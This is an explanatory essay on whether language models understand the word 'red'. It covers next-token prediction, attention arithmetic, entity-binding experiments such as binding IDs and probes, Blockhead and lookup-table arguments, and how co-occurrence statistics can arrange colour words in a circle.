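# Do language models understand how words are used? Next-token prediction and the word "red"

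## Next-token prediction and the question about "red"

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until it has produced a sentence or an essay. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and they handle the English word "red" with little trouble. A current model will write that tomatoes have turned red, that a theatre ended its season in the red, that a girl has her grandmother's red hair, and that a man saw red when the neighbour's dog got into the garden. It will not normally replace "red" with "crimson" in the phrase "in the red".

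The training behind this skill is narrow. For most of it, developers give the program existing text, have it guess the next piece, and score the guess. Nobody shows it a tomato or points at anything red. The program still clearly learns something about "red". Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether this amounts to knowing the word, partly because they are answering different questions.

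### From text to hidden states

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a primer for researchers outside computer science, puts the usual length of the list at 50,000 to 200,000 entries, most of them whole words. The software splits rarer words into pieces. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4's software cuts into "met", "aph" and "ysics". A word as common as "red" normally has its own entry, and usually more than one, because "red" and "Red" are different strings of characters.

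Each token's identifying number is arbitrary, so the model also stores hundreds or thousands of other numbers for each token, called its embedding. These numbers start out random. As training adjusts them, tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. For example, the embedding for "cat" ends up near the one for "dog" and far from the one for "democracy".

A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, so "red" starts from the same numbers whether it describes debts or hair. The model then processes the text in layers, or stages of calculation, which give the two uses different numbers. A large model has several dozen layers. Each one computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for the token at every position and passes it to the next layer.

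A mechanism called attention brings context into a hidden state. For each position, the model calculates a set of weights over the text so far, larger where an earlier token bears more on the present one, and mixes in information from those places in proportion. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, attention can carry information from "class" to "it". As Laubrock (2026) explains for readers from psychology in *Represented but misread*, the state at a position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones. In "the theatre ended its season in the red", the hidden state at "red" can therefore take in information from "theatre" and "season". In "red hair", the noun comes after "red", so the model has to combine the two words in the state at "hair". Anyone studying how a model treats "red"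 must look at the neighbouring positions too.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for each of the 50,000 or more tokens on the list. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities add up to 1.

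### What the training scores

Suppose a text in the corpus, the body of text on which developers train the model, contains the words "The tomatoes had ripened to a deep", and the token that follows is "red". The penalty for the model's guess, its loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token:

loss = −ln P("red" | "The tomatoes had ripened to a deep")

The loss is 3.91 if the model gave "red" a probability of 0.02, and 0.51 if it gave "red" a probability of 0.6. The loss would be zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. An untrained, randomly initialized model that spread probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.5.

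The training software then works out how each score should have differed. The arithmetic is simple at this last stage. The score of the token that came gets a push upwards equal to 1 minus its probability, so 0.98 for the poor guess and 0.4 for the better one, and every other token gets a push downwards equal to its own probability. The software traces these pushes back through the layers to the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that fix how it calculates, and shifts each weight slightly. Then it takes more text and does the same again. Over the whole corpus, what training tries to make small is the average loss per token, which *ReMiT* (2026), a paper on a late phase of this training, writes as

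average loss = −(1/N) Σ ln P(token t | tokens before t)

where N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them.

The loss on the tomato sentence depends only on the probability of "red". A model that put its remaining 0.4 on "crimson" and a model that put it on "Tuesday" would both have a loss of 0.51, although "crimson" is a sensible alternative and "Tuesday" is nonsense. If a trained model gives "crimson" a higher probability than "Tuesday" here, that is because it was trained on other sentences in which "crimson" came after somewhat similar words.

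The average loss is also lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each word follows in the corpus. Imagine that the tomato phrase occurs a hundred times, followed by "red" in sixty cases, "orange" in twenty-five and "crimson" in fifteen. A model that assigns probabilities in exactly those proportions has an average loss of 0.94, the lowest possible. A model that gives 0.98 to "red" and 0.01 to each of the others does very well in the sixty cases, but so badly in the other forty that its average loss is 1.85. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls such a set of observed proportions an empirical next-token distribution. One can find it by counting for a short, common phrase, but a long passage usually occurs at most once in a corpus. What a model does with passages too rare for counting bears on the old objection that such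 a program is only a giant lookup table.

### Later training, and images

Developers call this first phase pretraining, which is a slightly misleading name because this phase is most of the training. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Further training turns the base model into an assistant.

The Allen Institute for AI published the training data and intermediate stages of its Olmo 3 model family, so we can compare the amount of base training with the amount of later training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, then two shorter phases on selected and longer documents. In the later training, the model first imitates example conversations, then learns from pairs of answers in which one is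 better than the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and a score for each answer is used to adjust its weights. For the larger model in the family, the base training took about 47 days and the later training about nine.

In many commercial systems, the scores are based on human preferences. Raters rank several answers to the same question, and developers train a second model to predict the rankings. They then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Unlike in pretraining, an answer about red wine stains can score highly for being helpful or true, regardless of how probable its wording is in the corpus.

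Probably little of the skill with "red" comes from these later stages. A base model is already good at continuing "The accounts were in the" with "red", and *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data* relies on recent evidence that many of a finished model's capabilities date from pretraining. The later stages matter more for what a model says when someone asks it a question. Laubrock compared six base models with their later-trained versions on two judgments, whether a human or an AI had written a text and whether a negated statement was true. Later training mainly changed how the models turned the information in their hidden states into answers. On average, it made the answers about authorship worse, but it fixed several models that had been judging negated statements badly. Neither task involves colour words, but the result is a reason to be careful with a chatbot's own account of how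 it uses "red".

The description so far fits a model trained only on text, which the leading models of 2026 are not. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists images, audio and video alongside text and code in the pretraining data, and Barolo notes that many current models learn from such mixtures. A model of this kind has processed photographs of tomatoes, so if it uses "red" well, its success doesn't show how much of the word can be learned from text. "Text-only" describes certain research models, such as Olmo 3, and a test case that philosophers still care about because it isolates what language alone can teach.

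### What the objective leaves open

People on both sides of the argument about understanding often try to settle it from the training objective. Sceptics who do so argue that because developers trained the system to predict tokens, it does nothing else and so cannot know anything about "red". Millière and Buckner named this the redescription fallacy in 2024. They pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is a collection of firing neurons. The low-level description may be true, but it leaves open what the parts do when they are organised in a particular way.

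In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in the inference. The first is to overlook the later training, which optimises a model for things other than predicting text. The second is to confuse the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. The second mistake is the important one for "red", because a base model with no later training already uses the word well.

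Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 blog essay, makes the same point with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. The essay's better evidence is a study by Anthropic researchers of how the model Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found that the model tracks quantities such as its position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by, in effect, rotating the curves. Nobody could have worked this out from the loss formula. The finding concerns line breaks and does not establish that anything comparable happens with colour words, but it shows that "it predicts the next token" can be true of a system while explaining almost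 nothing about how the system does it.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue instead from function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to refine it as one. On the paper's account, WD-40 remains a water displacer, however many people oil hinges with it, because its makers never reworked it for hinges. Language models resemble Play-Doh because later training reworks them to answer questions and give advice. This seems right about what the models are for, but it helps less with the question about "red", because a thing can have abilities outside its function. WD-40 does loosen hinges, and a base model could likewise have abilities that nobody trained it to have.

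Inferring understanding from next-token prediction is just as hasty. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, claims that predicting tokens requires understanding the world. It compares the sceptic to someone who thinks a picture stored as 1s and 0s cannot portray a red flower. The comparison shows that a simple code can represent rich content. But an image file can portray a red flower without knowing anything about flowers, so the comparison doesn't show that predicting tokens requires understanding.

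The page has a stronger example, a transcript in which a physics student questions a professor, where predicting the next words means predicting the professor's answer. A program that kept doing this well for questions unlike any in its corpus would have to contain something that tracks physics. Experiments are needed to find out how often a given model does this, and how often its corpus contained a near copy of the question. The same low loss on the tomato sentence could come from a memorised sentence, a habit of following "ripened to a deep" with "red", or a much more general ability to use colour words. This is why Millière and Buckner treat good performance as evidence of competence that further tests can overturn, for instance when a model passes a test and then fails a trivial variation of it.

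Barolo writes that language models have not understood a single word of their training text in the way that people understand a sentence, and have instead mapped the statistical distribution of language. He needs an argument that mapping this distribution rules out such understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues say, more carefully, that a next-word predictor could in principle use meanings, but that predicting words does not by itself show that it does. They expect much of the dispute to depend on whether a word's meaning could consist in the pattern of contexts in which it occurs.

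### Four questions about one word

"Does the model know what 'red' means?" bundles together at least four questions, and they call for different evidence.

The easiest question to test is whether the model uses "red" correctly, meaning where competent speakers would and only there. We can settle this by observing the model's behaviour, provided the test sentences are new enough to rule out recall.

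Passing would not show that a model represents the pattern of the word's use. "Red" is related to other words in orderly ways: it is closer to "orange" than to "green", it goes with "hair" in a way that "scarlet" does not, and after "in the" it can mean debt. To represent this pattern, a model must have internal states that carry information about it, the model must use those states for that information, and it must be possible for the states to be wrong. Researchers cannot establish this from output alone, so they have to read and alter the model's hidden states.

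Reference is the connection between a word and what it picks out in the world. When a model writes that a tomato is red, does "red" pick out the tomato's colour, as it does when a speaker uses it? Philosophers disagree about what makes that connection and whether it requires grounding in perception or action, so measurements inside the model can't settle the question by themselves. Someone can also refer to a thing without knowing much about how the word for it is used. A tourist who reads "vin rouge" off a menu has asked for red wine, but may not know that French speakers call red hair "roux" and not "rouge". A program might instead combine "red" with all the right words and still not refer to anything by it.

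Understanding is the hardest of the four to define because people disagree about what it requires. Some would accept the right inferences as enough, such as inferring that something red all over is not green all over. Others would want the model to be able to explain the word or pick out red things, and some hold that nobody fully understands "red" without having seen it.

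## What using "red" correctly demands of a predictor

A program that predicts text well has to use "red" correctly in very different contexts. The nine uses below are all ordinary English, but predicting them takes different kinds of information.

### Nine uses of one word

The noun determines which part of a thing "red" describes. A red apple has red skin, so if someone in a story bites into it, the flesh should turn out white. In a red watermelon, the flesh is red and the rind is not. The noun also determines the shade and the likely alternatives. Red hair is nearer to copper than to the red of a fire engine, and the alternatives are "blond", "brown", "black" and "grey". Red wine is often closer to purple, and its usual alternative is "white". A predictor should therefore continue a waiter's "red or" with "white", but it should predict that a red traffic light will turn "green".

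"In the red" means in debt, but the same three words begin "in the red dress", so a predictor that always treats them as meaning debt will often be wrong. It has to use the earlier words to work out whether a noun is coming. A full stop is likely after "the theatre ended its season in the red" but would be odd after "the woman in the red". Similarly, "saw red" is about anger, but "the driver saw red lights ahead" is not. The idiom can change tense, as in "sees red", but "saw crimson" doesn't mean "got angry". "Red herring" usually means a misleading clue, but "a very red herring" is a fish. In a history of the smoked-fish trade, "red herring" means a fish too, so the predictor has to take account of what the whole text is about.

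"Redder than" compares degrees of red, so if her face is redder than the curtains and the curtains are redder than the carpet, her face is redder than the carpet. This comparison doesn't extend to the idioms. A firm with bigger debts is deeper in the red, not redder. In "not red but orange", the word after "but" has to name a colour that excludes red, and usually one that somebody might have mistaken for it. "Not red but scarlet" works only as a fussy correction, because scarlet is a kind of red.

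Finally, suppose a story mentions a red cup and a blue plate, and three sentences later someone picks up the cup and the writer mentions its colour again. The corpus can't supply the colour, because this cup exists only in this story. The predictor has to keep "cup" paired with "red" and "plate" with "blue" across the sentences in between, and replace "red" if somebody paints the cup.

### From prediction to internal states

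Cases like these suggest an argument that a good predictor must have internal states that carry the relevant distinctions. It has three premises:

1. To keep its loss low, a model must vary its predictions with the context in the way that real text varies.
2. There are too many contexts for the model to store each one with its continuation.
3. A compact code that still predicts well must preserve the distinctions that govern how people use the word.

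*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) summarises a bolder version defended by Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI. He argues that predicting the next word is a kind of data compression, and that it drives a model to find the hidden laws behind the text and so to build a model of the world. The three premises support only the weaker claim that the model's internal states differ where the use of the word differs.

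The first premise is true only on average. Suppose a model handles "red herring" badly, and this adds 5 to its loss at one token in every ten million. Its average loss rises by 0.0000005, too little to notice. A low average loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has mastered any particular use. It does make mastery of the common uses very likely, and in a large corpus even rare uses come up often. In the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining, a one-in-ten-million case would occur about 590,000 times. The premise also sets a low standard of correctness, because the loss rewards agreement with the corpus, including its mistakes and falsehoods.

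The second premise rests on arithmetic. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible strings of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each step, there would still be 10²⁰ strings. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, so each weight would have to store more than 500 million strings. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a forum post, generalizes this argument. A lookup table needs an entry for every input it answers correctly, so it must grow as testers try more inputs, while a program that computes its answers can stay the same length. Anyone who knows a program's size can therefore rule out a lookup table by checking that the program answers enough inputs correctly.

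In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine without this limit, now known as Blockhead. He began from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, such as an hour. Blockhead has a list of every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side reads like a sensible person's. At each turn, it finds a conversation on the list that starts exactly as the present one has, and types the next line. It would handle the red cup perfectly without working anything out about cups or colours.

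Block concluded that Blockhead has no intelligence, and that whether a system is intelligent therefore depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner processes. The argument about "red" doesn't depend on who is right. Blockhead shows that fluent use is logically possible without a compact code for the distinctions behind it, so the argument applies only to systems too small to hold Blockhead's list, which include every real model.

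Real models do store some text, however. Millière and Buckner cite three studies from 2025. Prashanth and colleagues found that models memorise some training passages word for word, Morris and colleagues found that their capacity to do so is limited, and Padmakumar and colleagues found that they also write text that is absent from the corpus. Models are therefore not Blockheads. But writing a new sentence is easy. "The vicar's gatepost is redder than a boiled lobster" may never have appeared in print before, and a program could produce it by filling the blanks in a common pattern. A sceptic can accept that models write new sentences and still say that they mostly interpolate, succeeding on cases close to their training examples and failing on cases further away.

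A table could also save space by storing only short contexts. A table with a row for every pair of tokens would need 2.5 billion rows, which is feasible. It would record that "red" sometimes follows "in the", but its rows would be too short to include the theatre mentioned before those words, or a cup mentioned three sentences earlier. Storing short contexts therefore gets around the second premise only by failing to meet the first.

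Part of the third premise can be established without an experiment. A model computes its probabilities from the last hidden state, so two contexts that produce exactly the same state get the same predictions. Different words are likely to follow "The theatre ended its season in the red" and "The theatre dressed its ushers in the red". If a model predicts differently after them, the two states must differ.

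This doesn't show that the difference is orderly, since any two different jumbles of numbers would do. The order is supposed to come from compactness. Pietsch argues that training on varied text separates the words that affect what follows from those that don't. If we change "theatre" to "museum" in the first sentence, the likely continuation stays the same. If we change "ended its season" to "dressed its ushers", a noun such as "jackets" becomes likely. A model with limited capacity benefits from treating contexts alike when the differences between them don't affect the next word.

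### Could many shallow rules do the work?

A compact code could still consist of thousands of rules of thumb. One might be to treat "in the red" as debt if a word about money occurs in the last ten tokens. This would usually work, but it would fail on "the accountant in the red coat", so the model would need another rule for coats. With enough such rules, its loss could be very low. Its internal states would still carry distinctions, such as whether a money word is nearby, but no single state would stand for the debt sense of "red". The argument from prediction can't exclude this, because it shows only that some distinctions must survive.

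For grammar, there is evidence that models don't just use shallow rules of this kind. A rule that matched the verb to the nearest noun would continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which the subject and verb were adjacent. The models still made the two agree in new sentences with many words between them. In an earlier study, Lasri and colleagues erased the information about singular and plural from a model's hidden states, and the model got worse at agreement. But grammar is more regular than the uses of "red", so these results may not carry over.

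The red cup is a better test than the fire engine. A model may predict "red" for fire engines from a general association, but it can get the colour of a particular cup only from the preceding text, through attention.

### How context changes the state at "red"

Take the sentence "The theatre ended its season in the red". The hidden state at "red" starts out as the word's embedding. In each layer, the model multiplies the state at every position by three tables of learned numbers and gets three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. Write h for a hidden state and q, k and v for these lists. To update position i, the model compares its query with the key at every position j up to and including i:

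weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d), summed over all m ≤ i

The dot tells us to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The number d is the length of a query, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing merely because the lists are long. This is the softmax again, applied to positions in the text instead of tokens in the vocabulary. The model then adds a weighted mixture of the values to the old state:

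new hᵢ = hᵢ + W Σ weight(i, j) vⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

Here W is another learned table, which turns the mixture back into a list of full length. (Real models also rescale the numbers along the way.)

Suppose that, for the query at "red", the scores after division by √d are 3 for "season", 2 for "theatre", 1 for "in" and 0 for each of the other five tokens. These scores are invented, but a real model calculates weights from its scores in the same way. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and five 1s, which add up to 35.2. Dividing each exponential by this total gives "season" a weight of 0.57, "theatre" 0.21, "in" 0.08 and each of the others about 0.03. The two words that suggest a balance sheet therefore get more than three quarters of the weight in what the model adds to the state at "red". In "The woman in the red dress", the same tables would mix in different values and produce a different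 state at "red".

Models do this several times in parallel. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers, each with 12 sets of tables, called heads. Its hidden states are 768 numbers long and its queries are 64 numbers long, so √d is 8. After attention, a second network processes each position separately, and the model also adds its result to the state. By the next layer, the state at "season" includes information from "theatre" and "ended", so later layers can combine words that earlier layers have related.

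When the model predicts the word "red", the state at the preceding "the" has to carry whatever makes "red" more likely than "spring" or "evening", because there is not yet a state at "red" to alter. In the cup example, too, the information has to reach the position just before "red" for the model to write the word.

### Keeping the red cup apart from the blue plate

"The cup is red, the plate is blue" contains the same words as "The cup is blue, the plate is red". A record of which words occurred would be the same for both sentences, so the model must also store which colour goes with which object. Researchers call this binding.

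*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that models match objects to their colours using abstract labels called binding IDs. On this account, the model's state at "red" is approximately the sum of two lists of numbers, one for the colour and one for the label "first pair". The state at "cup" contains a matching first-pair label, and the states at "plate" and "blue" contain second-pair labels. When asked about the cup, the model retrieves the colour whose label matches the cup's.

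They tested the idea on Meta's LLaMA-30b model with short texts that place Alice in the capital of one country and Bob in the capital of another, then ask where one of them lives. From 500 samples, they estimated the average difference between first-pair and second-pair labels. They then added this difference to the states for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second. If the account is right, this should swap the labels without changing the countries, so the model should answer that Alice lives in Bob's city. They did the same with the names. The table gives the model's accuracy, scored against the original text.

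| Change to the hidden states | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random numbers of the same size to both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Swapping both sets of labels restores the pairs, and accuracy recovers, as the account predicts. Random changes of the same size have no effect, so the effect depends on the direction of the change.

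The labels also carried over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels in texts about three people and three capitals with label differences taken from texts about coloured shapes. The model's accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.33 for guessing and 0.88 with labels from the capitals texts. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model from the two families they tested. But they used only two or three pairs at a time, and on one question-answering task the model used another method.

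Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the labels partly encode the order in which a text introduces things. They located a small set of directions in the hidden states that encodes this order, and changing the states along those directions changed the bindings. For a while, a model seemed to simply retrieve "the colour in the second clause".

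This breaks down with longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights, using lists of up to 20 groups of related words. They designed texts so that different methods of retrieval would lead to different answers, then copied the hidden state at the last position from one text into the model's run on another. The models relied mainly on position at the beginning and end of the list, but position accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. There, the models also used the content of the clause (the colour that goes with "cup") and a direct pointer to the answer word. The pointer is necessary because attention runs only backwards. In "the cup is red", the state at "cup" can't contain "red", so a model asked "Which thing is red?" can't find the answer by searching for an object whose state contains that colour.

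A formula combining the three methods matched one model's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every answer the same probability. The researchers also put filler sentences between the groups, which is closer to the cup in the story. The pattern held up well with less filler, but by about 10,000 tokens, retrieval by content had weakened and position had become almost useless for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

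A cup in a story may also have several properties, such as being red, chipped and made of tin. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, tested two models with about 8 billion weights on texts that linked each person to several facts, such as a birthplace and a current home. In the middle layers, the hidden states formed a rough grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation. Shifting a state along the grid lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell. Disturbing the states within the grid cut accuracy sharply, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect. A property can also change during the story, as when someone repaints the cup. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, identified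 a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that carries the updated pairing forward after a change.

### When binding fails

Models also carry information that they don't use for a given question, so a probe, a simple classifier that reads information out of hidden states, can find information that plays little part in the model's answer. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave the model Qwen3-32B lists of characters with traits, like "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Their probe found that the states at Bob's words contain Alice's trait as well as his own. Changing Alice's trait in those states hardly affected the model's answer to whether anyone was tall, but altering the states at Alice's own words did change the answer. The copy at Bob's words mattered for other questions, such as who comes after Alice in the list.

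They also tried sentences in which two subject-verb pairs share one object: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." When asked what Bob prepares, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and several much larger models also often got it wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the leading models of late 2025, mostly got it right.

In other cases, the model's hidden state contains the right pairing even though the model answers wrongly. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models lists of eight pairs followed by a block of random tokens. When a model answered wrongly, a probe recovered the right answer about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. In a related test on eight models, they pushed the hidden state towards the answer the probe had read, without using any information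 about which answer was right. Accuracy rose by about 17 percentage points on average, although the push also made some correct answers wrong.

In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how many pairs a model could keep apart before its recall fell halfway from its single-pair accuracy to chance. Among open models with up to 12 billion weights, the number ranged from 3 to 24, the most they tested. Size alone didn't explain the range, since Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 across a 29-fold range of sizes. The median was 3 for models built with pre-2023 training methods and 16 for newer ones. For one OLMo 2 model, the number was 16 after pretraining and after each later stage of training, which fits the view that pretraining supplies most of this skill. These limits don't apply to the leading models of 2026, which are far larger.

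### Shortcuts and varied data

The binding experiments show that a model can have a general method for pairing words, but they don't explain why training would produce one instead of many separate shortcuts. Li and Webb (2026) investigated this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small models from scratch. In their main task, a model is given three arbitrary tokens in the pattern A-B-A or A-B-B, then the first two tokens of a new example, and has to supply the third. In some training sets, any token could play either role. In others, each token appeared only as an A or only as a B, so a model could rely on what it had learned about individual tokens.

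All the models scored close to 100% on new examples of the kind they had trained on, but they differed internally. Li and Webb altered the state that should encode the role and counted how often the answer switched to the one the other pattern requires. It switched in 98% of cases for models trained on tokens with free roles, and in almost none for models trained on tokens with fixed roles. When the researchers reversed the fixed roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but those with larger vocabularies passed. Training on more rules also helped. With 100 tokens, the switching rate was 5% after training on two rules and 95% after training on ten. Some models that began with shortcuts developed the general method after much longer training.

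They found the same thing with binding. Their models read sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with arbitrary tokens in place of the words, and had to answer "tall". After training on varied data, swapping the binding IDs switched the answer 100% of the time. This fell to 44% when each token had a fixed role in training, and to 23% when the vocabulary had only five tokens. A network without attention also reached 100% on varied data, so data variety mattered more than network design.

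The heuristics objection is therefore a matter of degree, and how far it applies probably differs from one use of "red" to another. English text describes thousands of kinds of object as red, and most of them also come in other colours, which should favour a general method for the cup. "Red herring" is more like a token with a fixed role, because it nearly always has its idiomatic sense. A shortcut would work almost as well as a deeper method there, so training does little to make a model learn more than the shortcut.

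Even a fully general method might concern only text. Millière and Buckner point out that when a model tracks the grammatical roles of words, those states serve a purpose within language, and whether any of the model's states are about things outside language is a further question. The same caution applies to binding, since Li and Webb's models perfectly bound tokens that had no meaning. A model could keep "red" with "cup" and "blue" with "plate" in the same way if the colour words were nonsense syllables, and without any information that red is closer to orange than to blue.

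## How word statistics give rise to a colour circle

People usually arrange the hues in a circle that runs from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to purple and back to red. Some texts in a corpus describe this colour wheel, but a model may not need them to learn which colours are close together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that a very simple model can arrange words in a circle using only counts of how often words occur near each other. The paper's best evidence for circles comes from the months of the year. Much of the argument also applies to colours, but parts of it have not been tested on them.

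### The company a word keeps

In 1954, the American linguist Zellig Harris argued that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their typical contexts tend to differ. The British linguist J. R. Firth expressed the idea in 1957 as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Linguists now call the idea that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts the distributional hypothesis.

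How often two words appear together is different from how similar their contexts are. "Red" often appears next to "herring", but the two words have little in common. "Red" and "crimson" seldom appear together, because a writer usually chooses one or the other, but both appear near "lips", "velvet" and "blood". On the distributional hypothesis, "red" should therefore be closer in meaning to "crimson" than to "herring". This kind of similarity is loose, however, and can include opposites. "Hot" and "cold" appear in very similar contexts, since people use both to describe weather, soup and taps.

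People may learn from the same evidence. In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan argue that learners can align their word meanings with their community's by observing how others use the words. This helps most with words for things nobody can point at.

### From counts to coordinates

Raw counts are a poor measure of company because nearly every English word occurs near "the". Researchers instead compare how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. The standard measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

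PMI(i, j) = ln [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that two words drawn from the same short stretch of text are i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of the two words on their own. If "red" makes up one word in 2,000 and "tomato" one in 50,000, the pair would come up by chance once in 100 million draws. If it actually comes up once in 5 million, the ratio is 20 and the PMI is about 3. The PMI is zero if a pair occurs as often as it would by chance, and negative if it occurs less often.

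Simple embedding models compress a table of such numbers. The best known, word2vec (2013), has embeddings but no layers or attention, so "red" has the same embedding in every context. Training moves the embeddings of two words closer together if the words often occur together, and further apart if they are unrelated. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that if the embeddings had enough dimensions, the best embeddings for this training task would reproduce the PMI table.

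In practice, the embeddings have a few hundred numbers and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, so the model has to leave most of the table out. It keeps the main patterns. A pattern, in this sense, assigns one number to every word. Take a word's row in the table, multiply each entry by the pattern's number for that column, and add up the results. For a few special patterns, doing this for every word gives back the same pattern multiplied by a constant. The pattern is then an eigenvector of the table and the constant is its eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues account for more of the table. In 2025, Karkada and other colleagues showed that word2vec approximately keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues and gives each word a coordinate on each of them:

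coordinate of a word = the pattern's number for that word × √eigenvalue

The calculation uses a close relative of PMI, because PMI itself is minus infinity for two words that never occur together:

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i) P(j))

This normalised co-occurrence ranges from −2 to 2. Like PMI, it is zero for pairs that occur together as often as chance predicts.

### Why a cycle in the counts gives a loop

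Some words, such as the names of the months, have a natural order that comes back round to its start. The proof by Karkada and colleagues assumes that how often two of these words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the cycle. Under this symmetry, January and March would have the same normalised co-occurrence as June and August.

If the words are also equally spaced, the embeddings have a simple form. For n words, where word i sits at angle θᵢ on the cycle, the patterns come in pairs, and the position of the word on pair k is

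√(2λₖ / n) × (cos kθᵢ, sin kθᵢ)

where λₖ is the eigenvalue the two patterns share. For k = 1, these points lie on a circle in the order of the cycle.

The symmetry produces the waves. Under the assumption, each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place. Multiplying the table by a pattern adds shifted copies of that pattern, with equal weight for shifts in both directions. If the pattern is a wave that rises and falls once around the cycle, the sum is the same wave multiplied by a constant, its eigenvalue. The sine is the cosine shifted a quarter of the way round, so it has the same eigenvalue, and plotting the two against each other gives a circle.

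Other waves are faster and go round twice or more (k = 2, 3 and so on). Which wave has the largest eigenvalue depends on how co-occurrence changes with distance. If nearby words occur together most, it is the slowest wave, because nearby words have similar values on it and their contributions add up. On a faster wave, many of the contributions cancel. The faster waves still bend the loop out of its plane. In three dimensions, the months form a saddle shape, labelled "Calendar Pringles" in the paper.

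### Six colours on a ring

An invented example shows how this would work for colours. Red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple form a ring, and the normalised co-occurrence is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.1 for words two steps apart and 0 for opposites. A value of 0.5 means that two words occur together about 1.7 times as often as chance predicts. The last column gives the resulting positions.

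| | red | orange | yellow | green | blue | purple | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | (0.68, 0) |
| orange | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | (0.34, 0.59) |
| yellow | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | (−0.34, 0.59) |
| green | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | (−0.68, 0) |
| blue | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | (−0.34, −0.59) |
| purple | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.34, −0.59) |

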